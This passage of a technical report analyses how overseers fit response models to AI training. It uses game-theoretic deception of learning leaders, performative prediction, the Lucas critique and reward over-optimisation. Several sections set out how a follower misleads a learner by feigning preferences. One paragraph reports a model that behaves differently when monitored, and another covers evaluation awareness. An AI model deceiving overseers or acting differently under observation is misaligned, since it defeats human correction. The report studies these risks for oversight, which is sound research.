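To recover the weights themselves, the leader has to vary its moves enough to satisfy persistent excitation, the condition from adaptive control. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate then comes within any chosen distance of the true weights in finite time, as long as the leader sets its error threshold low enough. The leader only needs to add this variation after learning has switched off. If the weights are still wrong, the varied moves produce errors above the threshold and learning starts again. In the actor example, one round with no charge would be enough. The actor would choose t + 1 where the model predicts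 t + 1.31, and this observation, together with the one at a charge of 2, determines both weights.

All this assumes that some set of weights reproduces the follower exactly. If none does, let m be the largest observation error that remains under the best available weights. The leader keeps its guarantee on predictions if both thresholds are above m. With lower thresholds, it would keep adjusting the weights in response to errors that no weights can remove, and might move away from the best weights.

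The guarantee on the weights weakens more. The leader can only guarantee that the parameter error stays below a value somewhat above 2m divided by the square root of the average excitation. If m is 0.1, the weights may be off by 0.4 when the excitation is 0.25 and by 2 when it is 0.01, so even a slightly wrong model can lead to large errors in the weights when variation is weak. As with robust control, the leader has to know a bound on m in advance.

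### A router and an attacker

In the first simulation, the leader is a router that splits one unit of traffic between two links, and the follower is an attacker with enough junk traffic to block one link. The attacker always blocks the busier link, so the router's best plan is an even split, which gets half the traffic through. The router starts without this rule. It divides the possible splits into four ranges and estimates how much junk traffic each link receives in each range, so it has eight weights to estimate.

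The router found the even split within 10,000 units of time. Without random noise in its moves, its predictions were accurate near that split but not everywhere. When Yang and colleagues briefly added noise, the router recovered all eight weights, and its predictions were accurate for every split.

They then changed the attacker's goal so that traffic on link 2 counted only a third as much. The attacker now blocked link 1 whenever that link carried more than a quarter of the traffic. The router's predictions failed and learning resumed. The router ended up sending roughly a quarter of its traffic down link 1 as a decoy, while the rest got through on link 2. This happened with or without the added noise.

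So the scheme can handle a sudden drift that shows up at the current move, but it can miss one that doesn't. Suppose the attacker had instead changed only its response to uneven splits, and had begun to block link 1 whenever that link carried less than a quarter of the traffic. The router could then have delivered everything by sending it through link 2. But at an even split there would have been no error, so learning would have stayed off and the router would have kept delivering only half. Adaptive controllers can miss changes in the same way during quiet periods, and only an occasional experiment can reveal them.

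A second simulation had three links and an attacker who could block two of them. The router used 1,200 weights, but no choice of them could reproduce the attacker's behaviour, because the attacker could switch links in the middle of a range. The mismatch was at least 1, while the error threshold was 0.002, so the theorem doesn't cover this run. The observation error still went to zero, and the router found the best split. The large mismatch is a worst case over all possible moves, and the errors near the best split were much smaller.

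The number of weights is more worrying. With twenty ranges per link, a grid needs 1,200 weights for three links but would need about five trillion for ten. A training signal can easily have ten adjustable parts, so an overseer would need a model with far more structure than a grid, with a greater risk that the structure is wrong.

### A follower that plays a part

The router's attacker responds sincerely, meaning that it always chooses the available response it actually most prefers. A follower that knows the leader is learning may do better by responding as if it had different preferences.

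The simplest example comes from *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019). A defender has one guard for two sites, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack succeeds at either. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failed attack. The defender doesn't know the attacker's gains, so she tries different ways of dividing the guard's time and watches where the attacker strikes.

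If the attacker responds sincerely, the defender learns to guard A three quarters of the time. Attacking either site is then worth 0.75 to the attacker. By the usual convention, the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks A. If the attacker instead behaves throughout as if A were worth only 1, the defender concludes that the sites are equally attractive and divides the guard's time evenly.

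| The attacker behaves as if | Guard's time at A and B | Attacker's true payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 3 (the truth) | 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| A is worth 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

By pretending to value the sites equally, the attacker doubles both its own payoff and the defender's loss. More varied experiments would not help the defender, because the attacker responds to each one exactly as it would if it really valued the sites equally.

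Her response model predicts every attack correctly as long as the attacker keeps pretending, and an even division is the best reply to the behaviour it predicts. She still loses, because the attacker's behaviour depends on her plan to learn from it. In this report's terms, this is an induced change, and it begins before she has made any adjustment. If the attacker stopped pretending once she had settled on a plan, she would have a different problem, because her model would then be wrong as well.

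Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, an attacker can always do as well as possible by steering the defender to her *maximin strategy*, the plan that does best against the worst possible attacker. She could have computed that plan without observing anyone, so she gains nothing by learning.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends this to all Stackelberg games with finitely many moves. It shows that a follower can induce any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin payoff, and can quickly compute which false preferences to act on.

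One example resembles a negotiation. The leader gains 1 if the follower cooperates while she stands firm. The follower gains 1 from cooperating if she gives way and nothing if she stands firm, but he can also walk away with a safe payoff, for example 0.1. A leader who knows these payoffs stands firm 90% of the time, the most she can while keeping him cooperating, and he gets 0.1 on average. If he acts as if the safe payoff were worth 1, she concludes that she has to give way every time to keep him cooperating. He then gets 1 and she gets nothing.

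A leader could test for deception by looking for responses that no fixed set of preferences would explain. This test catches only careless liars because, as Birmpas and colleagues show, a follower gives up nothing by responding consistently with one set of false preferences.

### Making the pretence expensive

The leader has one advantage, because a follower who imitates another type has to keep imitating it. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows how a leader can exploit this. In its example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas, and a poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. The two types value the areas differently. If both behaved sincerely, the ranger's average payoff would be 0.25. But a type-A poacher does better by imitating type B, and a ranger who takes this at face value averages 0.

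The ranger can fix this by leaving both patrol plans almost unchanged but shifting the plan for type B very slightly, so that a type-B poacher prefers attacking area 2 to attacking area 1. This lowers her utility by 0.005 when the poacher really is type B. A type-A poacher who kept imitating type B would now have to attack area 2 as well, and he values that area so little that he does better by acting honestly. The ranger averages 0.2475, or 99% of what she would get from sincere poachers. If she used the best single plan for both types instead of trying to learn the poacher's type, she would average 0.

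The defender has to design her replies to all possible reports together, because a change that stops one lie can encourage another. For the guard and the two sites, Gan and colleagues suggest taking one percentage point of the guard's time away from B after the defender has computed her plan. This stops an attacker from pretending that the sites are equally valuable, since he would have to attack B to keep up the pretence and would gain only 0.51, less than the 0.75 from honesty. But if the defender made the same cut whatever she had learned, an attacker could act as if A were worth 99. Her plan would then put the guard at A 99% of the time, and the cut would leave B with no protection. The attacker would gain 1 by attacking B, and the defender would lose 1. Gan and colleagues give an algorithm for designing the replies together.

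Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that with many follower types, finding even a roughly optimal policy is intractable in general. The problem is tractable if the number of types is small and fixed, or if the leader may randomise between outcomes and insists on a policy under which honesty is always the follower's best choice. In either case, she has to start with a list of the types she might face and their probabilities, and nobody has such a list for neural networks.

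Deception may also matter less than the examples suggest. In the same paper's simulations of randomly generated games, a leader who naively believed a deceitful follower usually did almost as well as one who faced a sincere follower. A lie that helped the follower often helped the leader too, because their interests were only partly opposed. The leader's loss grew with the number of possible follower types, and became clear when some types were more hostile than others. An overseer should therefore worry most about deception when she is unsure how far the system's aims conflict with her own, and this is also when she most wants to learn about the system.

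The remedy fails if the follower can stop pretending once the leader stops learning, because it then no longer bears the consequences of the pretence. Gan, Xu and colleagues leave this case to future work, but expect that a policy of this type would still do at least as well as the best single plan. This case seems more relevant to AI, since developers usually test a system heavily before release and then use it in situations they observe less closely.

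### Followers that look ahead

A follower gains from misleading the leader only if it cares about later rounds. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) assume that the follower discounts the future, so a payoff one round away is worth γ times as much as the same payoff now, where γ is below 1. To make deception unprofitable, the leader waits D rounds before acting on anything she observes.

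If the leader waits D rounds before acting on the follower's responses, an insincere response today can't affect the leader's moves until then. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ, everything the follower could gain after the delay is worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) to it today, so it won't sacrifice more than this by responding insincerely. A delay of 44 rounds brings this bound below 0.1 when γ is 0.9, but it takes nearly 690 rounds when γ is 0.99. If the follower doesn't discount the future at all, no delay is long enough.

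Even a small incentive to lie can corrupt the data, because the best plans in these games often leave the follower nearly indifferent between two responses. The guard's plan of three quarters and one quarter makes both sites worth exactly 0.75, so the attacker can switch sites without losing anything. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore design learning methods that still work when some answers near such points are wrong. With these methods, the leader's total loss in security games grows only roughly logarithmically with the number of rounds, plus an amount that depends on the follower's patience.

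Waiting makes it harder for an overseer to keep up with drift. In the earlier example, where the bias rises by 0.1 a round, she had to refit at least every five rounds for refitting to be worthwhile. With a delay of 44 rounds, her estimate would be useless long before she acted on it. If a system is both drifting and patient, she can't solve the problem by choosing the right delay.

Learning can fail completely when the follower is at least as patient as the leader. Imagine a buyer who values a product at either 3 or 1, with equal probability, and who may buy one every round. A seller who always charges 3 earns 1.5 a round on average. If she instead starts at 3 and drops the price to 1 after a refusal, a buyer with the higher value will refuse once and pay 1 from then on, so she will earn at most 1 a round. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic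 Interactions?*, call the general result the "No Learning Theorem". Under this theorem, no pricing plan that responds to past purchases beats the best fixed price against a patient, strategic buyer whose valuation never changes.

They also argue that pricing is unusual. In randomly generated games, the probability that a leader can profit from learning about a fully strategic follower approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows. One of their methods is close to a two-stage scheme in which the leader learns for the first few rounds and then exploits the result. This method consistently beat the other heuristic they tested.

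One assumption is that the leader maximises her average payoff over types whose probabilities she knows. Albert and colleagues note earlier findings that a fixed plan is optimal for leaders who plan for the worst case, so a cautious overseer would have less to gain. The second assumption is that the leader commits in advance to how she will use whatever she learns. Without such a commitment, workers hold back because good output this year brings a higher quota next year, a well-known problem called the *ratchet effect*. Developers retrain their systems whenever they see a reason to, and it's hard to see how they could credibly promise otherwise, so the ratchet effect seems to describe their position better.

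### Followers that are still learning

The followers discussed so far know their own payoffs and calculate their responses. A trained network is closer to a follower that learns by trial and error. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies such a follower, which uses a bandit algorithm to choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The algorithm takes each option's average reward so far, adds a bonus if the option has rarely been tried, and picks the option with the highest total.

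Here the leader can deceive the follower. She first makes one response rewarding, which raises its average reward, and then changes her behaviour so that a different response would be better for the follower. The follower keeps giving the old response for a while because its past rewards keep its average high. The paper proves that, in a defined class of games, such a leader earns strictly more in total than she could against a follower who always gives the best response.

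The effect can last a long time. Suppose, leaving the bonus aside, that a response has paid 1 in each of 100 rounds, while the alternative averages 0.5. If the first response now pays nothing, its average takes another 100 rounds to fall to 0.5. An overseer who measured behaviour during those rounds would conclude that removing the reward had no effect. Her measurements would be accurate, but her model would include only the current reward, when the response depends on the history of rewards. She would have to wait until the behaviour settled or add the history to her model, which would require many more observations.

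### Data gathered under observation

The same problem can arise without deliberate lying if an AI system behaves differently when someone is watching. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that in a model deliberately built with certain traits, further training could widen the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour, even though the reward didn't favour such a gap. A response model fitted only to data collected under monitoring could predict monitored behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about unmonitored behaviour, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

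A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found almost none in their own model, before or after the further training, but they note that it could distort any behavioural test of the most advanced models. A change in evaluation awareness during training would matter for a two-stage scheme, because the overseer estimates a signal's effect by comparing measurements from before and after training. The error cancels out of that comparison only if the test misses the same amount of misbehaviour both times. Suppose a stronger penalty lowers the actor's bias from 1 to 0.8, while the part that the test misses grows from 0 to 0.3. The measured bias then falls from 1 to 0.5, so the overseer's estimate of the penalty's effect is two and a half times the real effect.

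## Predictors that change the outcomes they predict

Economists have also faced the problem of induced change. By the early 1970s they had fitted large statistical models to data on income, prices and investment, and used them to compare policies that no government had tried. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such comparisons were invalid, however well the models forecast. People decide how much to spend, invest and charge partly by what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes the relations that the economists had estimated. Economists now call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

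One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. In his account, output rises above its trend only when prices rise faster than sellers expected, because a seller whose own price goes up can't tell whether the product has become more valuable or all prices are rising. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation adds half a percent to output, and inflation has averaged 2% for years. An economist would see output 0.5% above trend in years of 3% inflation, and might infer that a steady 5% would add 1.5%. But once sellers expect 5%, it adds nothing, so the fitted relation is accurate only while the old policy lasts.

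The error can be large. An earlier study had estimated how tax credits affect investment by assuming that firms treat every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses a credit to fight recessions switches it on and off, and firms hurry to invest before it disappears. For a credit that lasts one year at a time, with an average gap of five years, Lucas calculates that switching it on raises the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the assumption of permanence implies, though he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower the figure somewhat. If an AI system can distinguish a trial from a lasting change, an overseer who tries out a reward briefly before adopting it permanently could make the opposite mistake and overestimate its effect.

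Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well in the short run. Forecasters kept correcting their equations for recent errors, which works much like a forgetting factor, but this did not help them predict the effects of an untried policy. He proposed estimating how people's behaviour varies with the policy rule itself, which amounts to fitting a response model. He thought this was feasible only for rules that people know and understand, since otherwise nobody can predict what they will come to expect. Keynesian economists later tested how far such changes in behaviour explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and they mostly blamed other causes. The logic of the critique is sound, but the size of the effect has to be measured case by case.

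### Risk under a predictor's own influence

Machine learning predictors can also change the outcomes they predict. A bank may use predictions of default to set interest rates, and applicants may then change their finances to get a better rate. If they do, the bank's training data no longer describe its applicants. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general framework for such cases.

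In this framework, θ stands for the parameters of a predictor. The *distribution map*, D, gives the distribution of data that would follow if someone put predictor θ into use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the predictor does on an observation z. The *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over observations z drawn from D(θ).

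Because θ appears twice, a learner can lower the risk by predicting better or by making the outcomes easier to predict. For an overseer, θ corresponds to the training signal, D to the response map, and the loss to whatever the overseer dislikes about the resulting behaviour. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this setup is closely related to Stackelberg games.

*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) gives an example in which a forecaster announces a number θ between 0 and 1, and the announcement biases a coin. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.3θ², where the coefficients 0.1 and 0.3 are invented for illustration. The loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. The performative risk is then 0.5 − 0.9θ + 1.1θ² − 0.6θ³, which falls steadily from 0.5 at θ = 0 to 0.1 at θ = 1, so the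 best forecast is 1, even though it makes heads only 90% likely.

A forecaster who retrains on the latest data never reaches the minimum risk. Starting from a forecast of 0, she sees heads half the time and announces 0.5. Heads then come up 62.5% of the time, so she announces 0.625, and she continues this way until she settles at about 0.74. Her forecast now matches the frequency of heads, but her risk is 0.194, almost twice the minimum. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*. Retraining converges to a stable forecast if the predictor affects the data weakly enough, as with the biased actor whose reaction strength g was below 1.

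*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because data collected at a stable point cannot refute the predictor. An overseer who retrains until the measurements match her expectations may have reached only such a point.

### Planning with a model that may be wrong

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proposed a two-stage method that models the distribution map and then optimises as if the model were true. According to Lin and Zrnic, earlier proofs that such methods find the best predictor assumed that the model had the right form. Lin and Zrnic asked whether the method still helps when the model has the wrong form.

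In their protocol, the learner first deploys randomly chosen predictors and records an outcome for each. She then picks a family of possible distribution maps and finds the one that best fits these records. Finally, she computes which predictor would have the lowest performative risk if the fitted map were correct. This last step uses no new data, since she can simulate the fitted map as often as she likes.

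Suppose the forecaster with the coin knows that her announcements affect the probability of heads, but not how. She assumes the probability is 0.5 + βθ, which leaves out the squared term, and estimates β from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, least squares gives β = 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.325. Under this model the best forecast is (1 − β)/(2 − 4β), or about 0.964. Its true risk is 0.117, which is 0.017 above the minimum. Plain retraining ended 0.094 above the minimum, so in this case fitting the wrong model works much better than fitting no model.

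Lin and Zrnic prove that this *excess risk* never exceeds twice the sum of the misspecification error and the statistical error. The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all available predictors, between the true risk and the risk computed from the model that unlimited data would produce. The statistical error is the largest gap, over the same predictors, between the risk computed from that model and the risk computed from the model fitted to the actual data.

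To prove this, let e be the sum of the two errors, so that the fitted model's estimate of the risk is never wrong by more than e. The chosen predictor's true risk is then at most its estimated risk plus e. Its estimated risk is no higher than that of the predictor with the lowest true risk, because the learner chose the predictor with the lowest estimated risk. The best predictor's estimated risk is, in turn, at most its true risk plus e. The chosen predictor's true risk therefore exceeds the minimum by at most 2e.

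For the coin, the misspecification error is 0.075, reached at a forecast of 1. The theorem therefore allows an excess risk of up to 0.15 with unlimited data, about nine times the forecaster's actual excess risk. The bound limits how large the loss can be, but it can be a poor estimate of the actual loss.

A model can be misspecified in ordinary ways. In one of the paper's examples, most people respond as the model assumes, but a fraction p behave arbitrarily. If losses lie between −B and B, they add at most 4Bp to the excess risk, so the model need not explain everyone. In another, the model leaves out one parameter of the predictor that does affect people, and the size of that parameter's effect limits the error.

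### Experiments in the wrong range

If a cautious forecaster tries only forecasts between 0 and 0.2, the same linear model gives β = 0.145 and a best forecast of 0.60. That forecast has an excess risk of 0.126, which is higher than the excess risk from retraining without any model of the reaction.

| How the forecaster chooses | Final forecast | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a linear model to forecasts from 0 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.017 |
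| Retrains and ignores the reaction | 0.74 | 0.094 |
| Fits a linear model to forecasts from 0 to 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.126 |

Her data would give her no sign that her model is wrong. Within the range she tried, its probability of heads is always within 0.003 of the truth. The gap is widest at a forecast of 0.2, where she would need about 28,000 flips to bring the standard error down to the size of the gap. But at a forecast of 1, her model gives heads a probability of 64.5%, and the true probability is 90%. The forecaster who tried the whole range has a worse fit at 0.2 but a much smaller gap at 1, about 0.075. This second forecaster would need only 16 flips at a forecast of 1 to bring the standard error down to the size of that gap, so she could soon decide to add a squared term to her model.

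This happens because the proof uses the model's error at only two predictors, the chosen one and the best one. Even a strict test of the fit at other predictors gives little information about the error at these two. Lin and Zrnic ask for exploration that is "dispersed enough" to capture varied reactions, and the coin example suggests that it should also reach the region where the learner expects to act. A narrow range also requires more data, since the forecaster who stays below 0.2 needs more than 25 times as many flips to estimate β equally precisely.

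If a forecast near 1 would be dangerous to try, she can move in stages. From 0.60, she tries forecasts between 0.4 and 0.8, refits the model to those alone, and gets 0.85. She then repeats this with forecasts between 0.65 and 1 and gets 1, the true optimum. Anderson and Gevers recommended a similar limit on each adjustment to a controller. Moving in stages won't always reach the optimum, because a model can match the frequencies around the current forecast and still be wrong about how they change as the forecast moves.

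### How much data a wrong model saves

Lin and Zrnic show that, under some regularity conditions, the statistical error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, but the misspecification error does not shrink. They compare their method with a bandit algorithm, which tries out different predictors without assuming a form for the reaction. The bandit algorithm has no misspecification error, but its excess risk shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters in the predictor.

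The table sets all constants to 1, ignores logarithms, and gives the model-based method a permanent error of 0.1.

| Observations | With a wrong model | Bandit, d = 1 | Bandit, d = 5 | Bandit, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

With one parameter, as in the coin example, both methods have the same rate and the wrong model only adds an error. With five parameters, the bandit method needs nearly a million observations to catch up, and with ten it needs about a hundred billion. The real constants could change these numbers a lot, but the model is clearly the better choice when the training signal has many adjustable parts.

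A richer response model has lower misspecification error but higher statistical error, because it has more parameters to estimate. Lin and Zrnic suggest that a learner with plenty of data and little idea of the true map could use a neural network as the response model. They concede that their approach may be of limited use to someone who knows very little about how the data arise. Most overseers of neural networks are in that position. However, Lin and Zrnic doubt that a model-free method would do better with a realistic amount of data.

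Their simulations compare the protocol with plain retraining and with derivative-free optimisation, which tries slightly altered predictors to estimate which direction lowers the risk. In the main simulation, 5,000 people with five features each change them to raise their predicted score. The penalty for changing a feature grows with the size of the change raised to a power ρ. In the response model, ρ is always 2.

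When the true ρ is 2, people change each feature in proportion to its weight in the predictor. When it is 3, the change grows only with the square root of the weight. At the paper's settings, a feature with a weight of 0.25 then changes by 0.58 and one with a weight of 1 by 1.15. Quadrupling the weight therefore only doubles the change, a pattern that no choice of β in the response model can reproduce.

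Lin and Zrnic ran each experiment ten times. With ρ at 2, the protocol's excess risk quickly approached zero. With ρ at 2.5 or 3, the protocol also settled quickly, but on a suboptimal predictor that more data could not improve. Retraining also settled on a predictor with excess risk. Derivative-free optimisation improved slowly throughout, so if it keeps converging to the optimum, it must eventually overtake a method that uses the wrong exponent. A separate simulation, in which outcomes followed a linear shift plus a quadratic term that the model omitted, showed the same pattern with 5 and with 10 parameters.

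They repeated the test on credit data with 17 features, using 1,500 of the 30,000 records as a base. The pattern was similar, though the protocol's accuracy advantage over retraining was smaller. The records were real but the reactions were simulated, so the results support the statistical theory but do not show that real borrowers respond this way.

### Confidence intervals around the wrong answer

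An overseer would also like to know how far to trust the chosen signal. In *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) develop confidence intervals for the predictor that the protocol selects, including cases where several learners influence each other's data. Their method adds machine-learning predictions of outcomes to the observed outcomes, corrects the predictions for bias, and uses the result to estimate the response model's parameters. They prove that, under their conditions, the estimate has the smallest possible variance in large samples.

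These intervals surround the predictor that would be best under the model fitted to unlimited data, which is the true optimum only if the model is right. The cautious forecaster could flip her coin 100,000 times and report a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.63, while the best forecast is 1. Zhang and colleagues describe their estimator as robust to mild misspecification, and if the model is nearly correct, the interval will be too. But the interval's width reflects only statistical error, so a narrow interval is no evidence that the learner chose the right form for the response model, though a reader could easily mistake it for such evidence.

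### When the reaction itself changes

Lin and Zrnic's theorem assumes a fixed distribution map. People may react to each predictor, but the same predictor must always produce the same distribution of outcomes. Drift breaks this assumption. If the true risk of some predictors has changed by up to m since the learner collected her data, the proof still works, but the bound becomes twice the sum of m and the two existing error terms. In the coin example, if the squared effect disappears after the forecaster has settled on 0.96, the best forecast becomes about 0.56 and her excess risk rises from 0.017 to 0.129. She would at least notice the change, since heads would fall from 88% of flips to 60%.

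In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study a setting where, in each round, a share α of the data comes from a source that ignores the predictor but may drift over time, and the rest comes from people who react to the predictor in a fixed way. They analyse plain retraining and compare it with each round's stable point, which moves as the first source drifts.

Data from actors who do not react makes retraining more stable. In the induced-change example with a reaction strength of 1.5, each refit made things worse. If 40% of the data came from actors who did not react, the effective strength would be 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and retraining would converge. However, if those actors change over time, the point that retraining converges towards also moves.

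Lee and Zrnic's bound on the total loss grows with the distance the stable point travels, divided by one minus the effective strength. For example, if the point moves by 0.1 a round, retraining can trail it by 0.2 when the strength is 0.5 and by 1 when the strength is 0.9. A drifting system is therefore harder to follow if it also reacts strongly to its overseer.

They checked this with simulated reactions to a credit-scoring model. When the unreactive group changed at random every round, the loss was smaller the faster that group's share shrank. When the group stayed fixed, the loss was larger the faster its share shrank, and retraining did best with unreactive people only. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) had already considered maps that depend on both time and the learner's decision, and also tracked the moving stable point.

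Tracking a stable point can still leave the learner far from the best predictor, as the coin showed. Lee and Zrnic analyse methods that track the optimum itself by repeatedly trying slightly different predictors. One method deploys two predictors each round, and its total excess risk over T rounds is at most of order d√T(1 + Δ), where Δ is the total distance the optimum moves. If Δ grows as fast as √T, the bound no longer guarantees that the average excess risk per round shrinks as T grows. Neither this work nor Lin and Zrnic's gives a corresponding guarantee for refitting a response model as the map moves.

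### From forecasts to training runs

The bound of twice the total error applies unchanged to training, because its proof doesn't require θ to be a predictor. An overseer can let θ be a set of rewards and z the behaviour of a system trained on them. She needs a loss that correctly reflects what she wants, and a response model whose errors are small at both the rewards she picks and the best ones.

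The rates are harder to transfer because each observation in the protocol comes with its own randomly chosen predictor. An overseer would need a separate training run for each observation, so n is the number of training runs, not the number of outputs.

She can keep the map fixed while she collects data by starting every run from the same saved copy of the network, but the fitted model describes only what training does to that copy. After she trains the system on the chosen signal, the next round starts from a different network, which may respond differently to the same rewards. Lin and Zrnic's theorem has no such dependence on history, though they note that real populations take time to adjust and suggest modelling this delay. For a network, the delay may never end, because its weights carry the effects of all its earlier training.

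The map may also have jumps. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that jumps are common when someone acts on a prediction only if it passes a threshold, and that they can quickly destabilise retraining. An AI system might likewise keep a bad habit under a range of small penalties and drop it entirely under a slightly larger one. A smooth response model fitted to the small penalties would miss this change, just as the cautious forecaster missed the squared effect.

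Perdomo's framework lets the data depend on the predictor. Lucas's objection goes further because it concerns people who anticipate policy. A system that understood its own training could likewise respond to the overseer's whole procedure, like the attacker who acted on false preferences. Present training works mainly by adjusting weights after the fact, so this matters only to the extent that a system can predict how its overseer will react to it. If it can, Lucas's remedy would be to estimate how behaviour depends on the procedure as well as on the current signal. Each observation would then be a complete training run under one procedure, and few overseers could carry out many of those.

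## Forecasting when training on an imperfect reward starts to hurt

An overseer who varies the length of training doesn't need a separate run for each observation. Developers can save copies of a language model as they train it, so a single run shows how its behaviour changes. They can try to forecast from the early copies when further training will start to do harm.

More training can do harm because people don't grade most of the answers. Developers pay people to compare a limited number of answer pairs, and train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer in a pair a person would prefer. The reward model scores every new answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. At first the answers usually improve. With more training the score keeps rising, but people would eventually judge the answers to be getting worse. The textbook *Reinforcement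 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this reward over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. Suppose the longer answer was the better one in every comparison people made. The reward model then gives longer answers higher scores. Training first makes thin answers more complete, which improves them, and then pads the complete answers, which still raises their scores.

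Ordinary random error in the scores would make quality rise more slowly than the score, but it would not make quality fall. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves with the same variance, then half of any rise in the score is real. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse in the direction that training pushes the answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount does no damage, because it still ranks the answers correctly. The paper also lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline, so an overseer shouldn't assume that every reward model will produce a rise and then a fall.

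### The curves of 2022

Measuring the rise and fall with human raters would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the *proxies*, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and graded the results with the gold model. Because the gold score defined true quality in this setup, they could measure true quality as often as they liked.

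They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Their measure of how far optimisation has gone is the *KL divergence* from the starting model. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the optimised model and the starting model give to the answer. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives about 6 units, called nats, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the curves use its square root, d. The gain in true quality over the starting model is

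d(A − Bd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(A − B log d) for reinforcement learning.

A larger A means quality rises faster at first, and a larger B means the gains run out sooner. Each curve is a response model for one setting, the amount of optimisation.

Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, a single value of A fitted every proxy, and only B fell as the proxies grew, so training against a larger proxy could go further before quality dropped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Above that number, more data helped, but A and B showed no clear trend as the data grew.

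Gao and colleagues predicted unseen results only with the best-of-n formula. They chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they went up to 60,000. They fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of each curve and compared it with the later part, but this was an easier test because they had already seen whole curves when they chose the formula. That formula also can't be right at the very start of the curve, where its slope is infinite.

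The curves show averages over many questions, and a single question can look quite different. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 (0.23) was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score (0.90) was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a gold score of −0.34.

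### Where to stop

The best stopping point for reinforcement learning is where the slope of d(A − B log d) is zero. The slope is A − B log d − B, so the best distance is d = exp(A/B − 1). Substituting this into the formula gives a peak gain of B × exp(A/B − 1).

The stopping point depends exponentially on the ratio A/B, so a small error in B can move it a long way. Suppose A is 1 and B is 0.3. All values in this example are invented. The table shows what happens when an overseer knows A but has the wrong B.

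| Believed B | Stops at d | Gain she expects | Gain she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 23.7 | 5.70 | 1.19 |
| 0.30 (correct) | 10.3 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 0.36 | 5.9 | 2.13 | 2.76 |

Overestimating B by a fifth loses her about a tenth of the possible gain, but underestimating it by a fifth loses more than 60%. If she believed B was 0.23, she would train until the model was slightly worse than when she started. Best-of-n sampling is much less sensitive to errors in B. Its peak is at d = A/(2B), and underestimating B by a fifth loses only about 6% of the gain.

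Even if the overseer is unsure about B, certainty equivalence gives the best average result, because the gain is linear in B. Suppose she thinks B is equally likely to be 0.24 or 0.36. Using the average, 0.30, she stops at 10.3 and expects a gain of 3.09. But if B turns out to be 0.36, she gains only 1.65. Stopping at 5.9 would raise the gain in that case to 2.13 but lower her expected gain to 2.76. I expect most overseers would accept this trade when the loss of quality could be dangerous.

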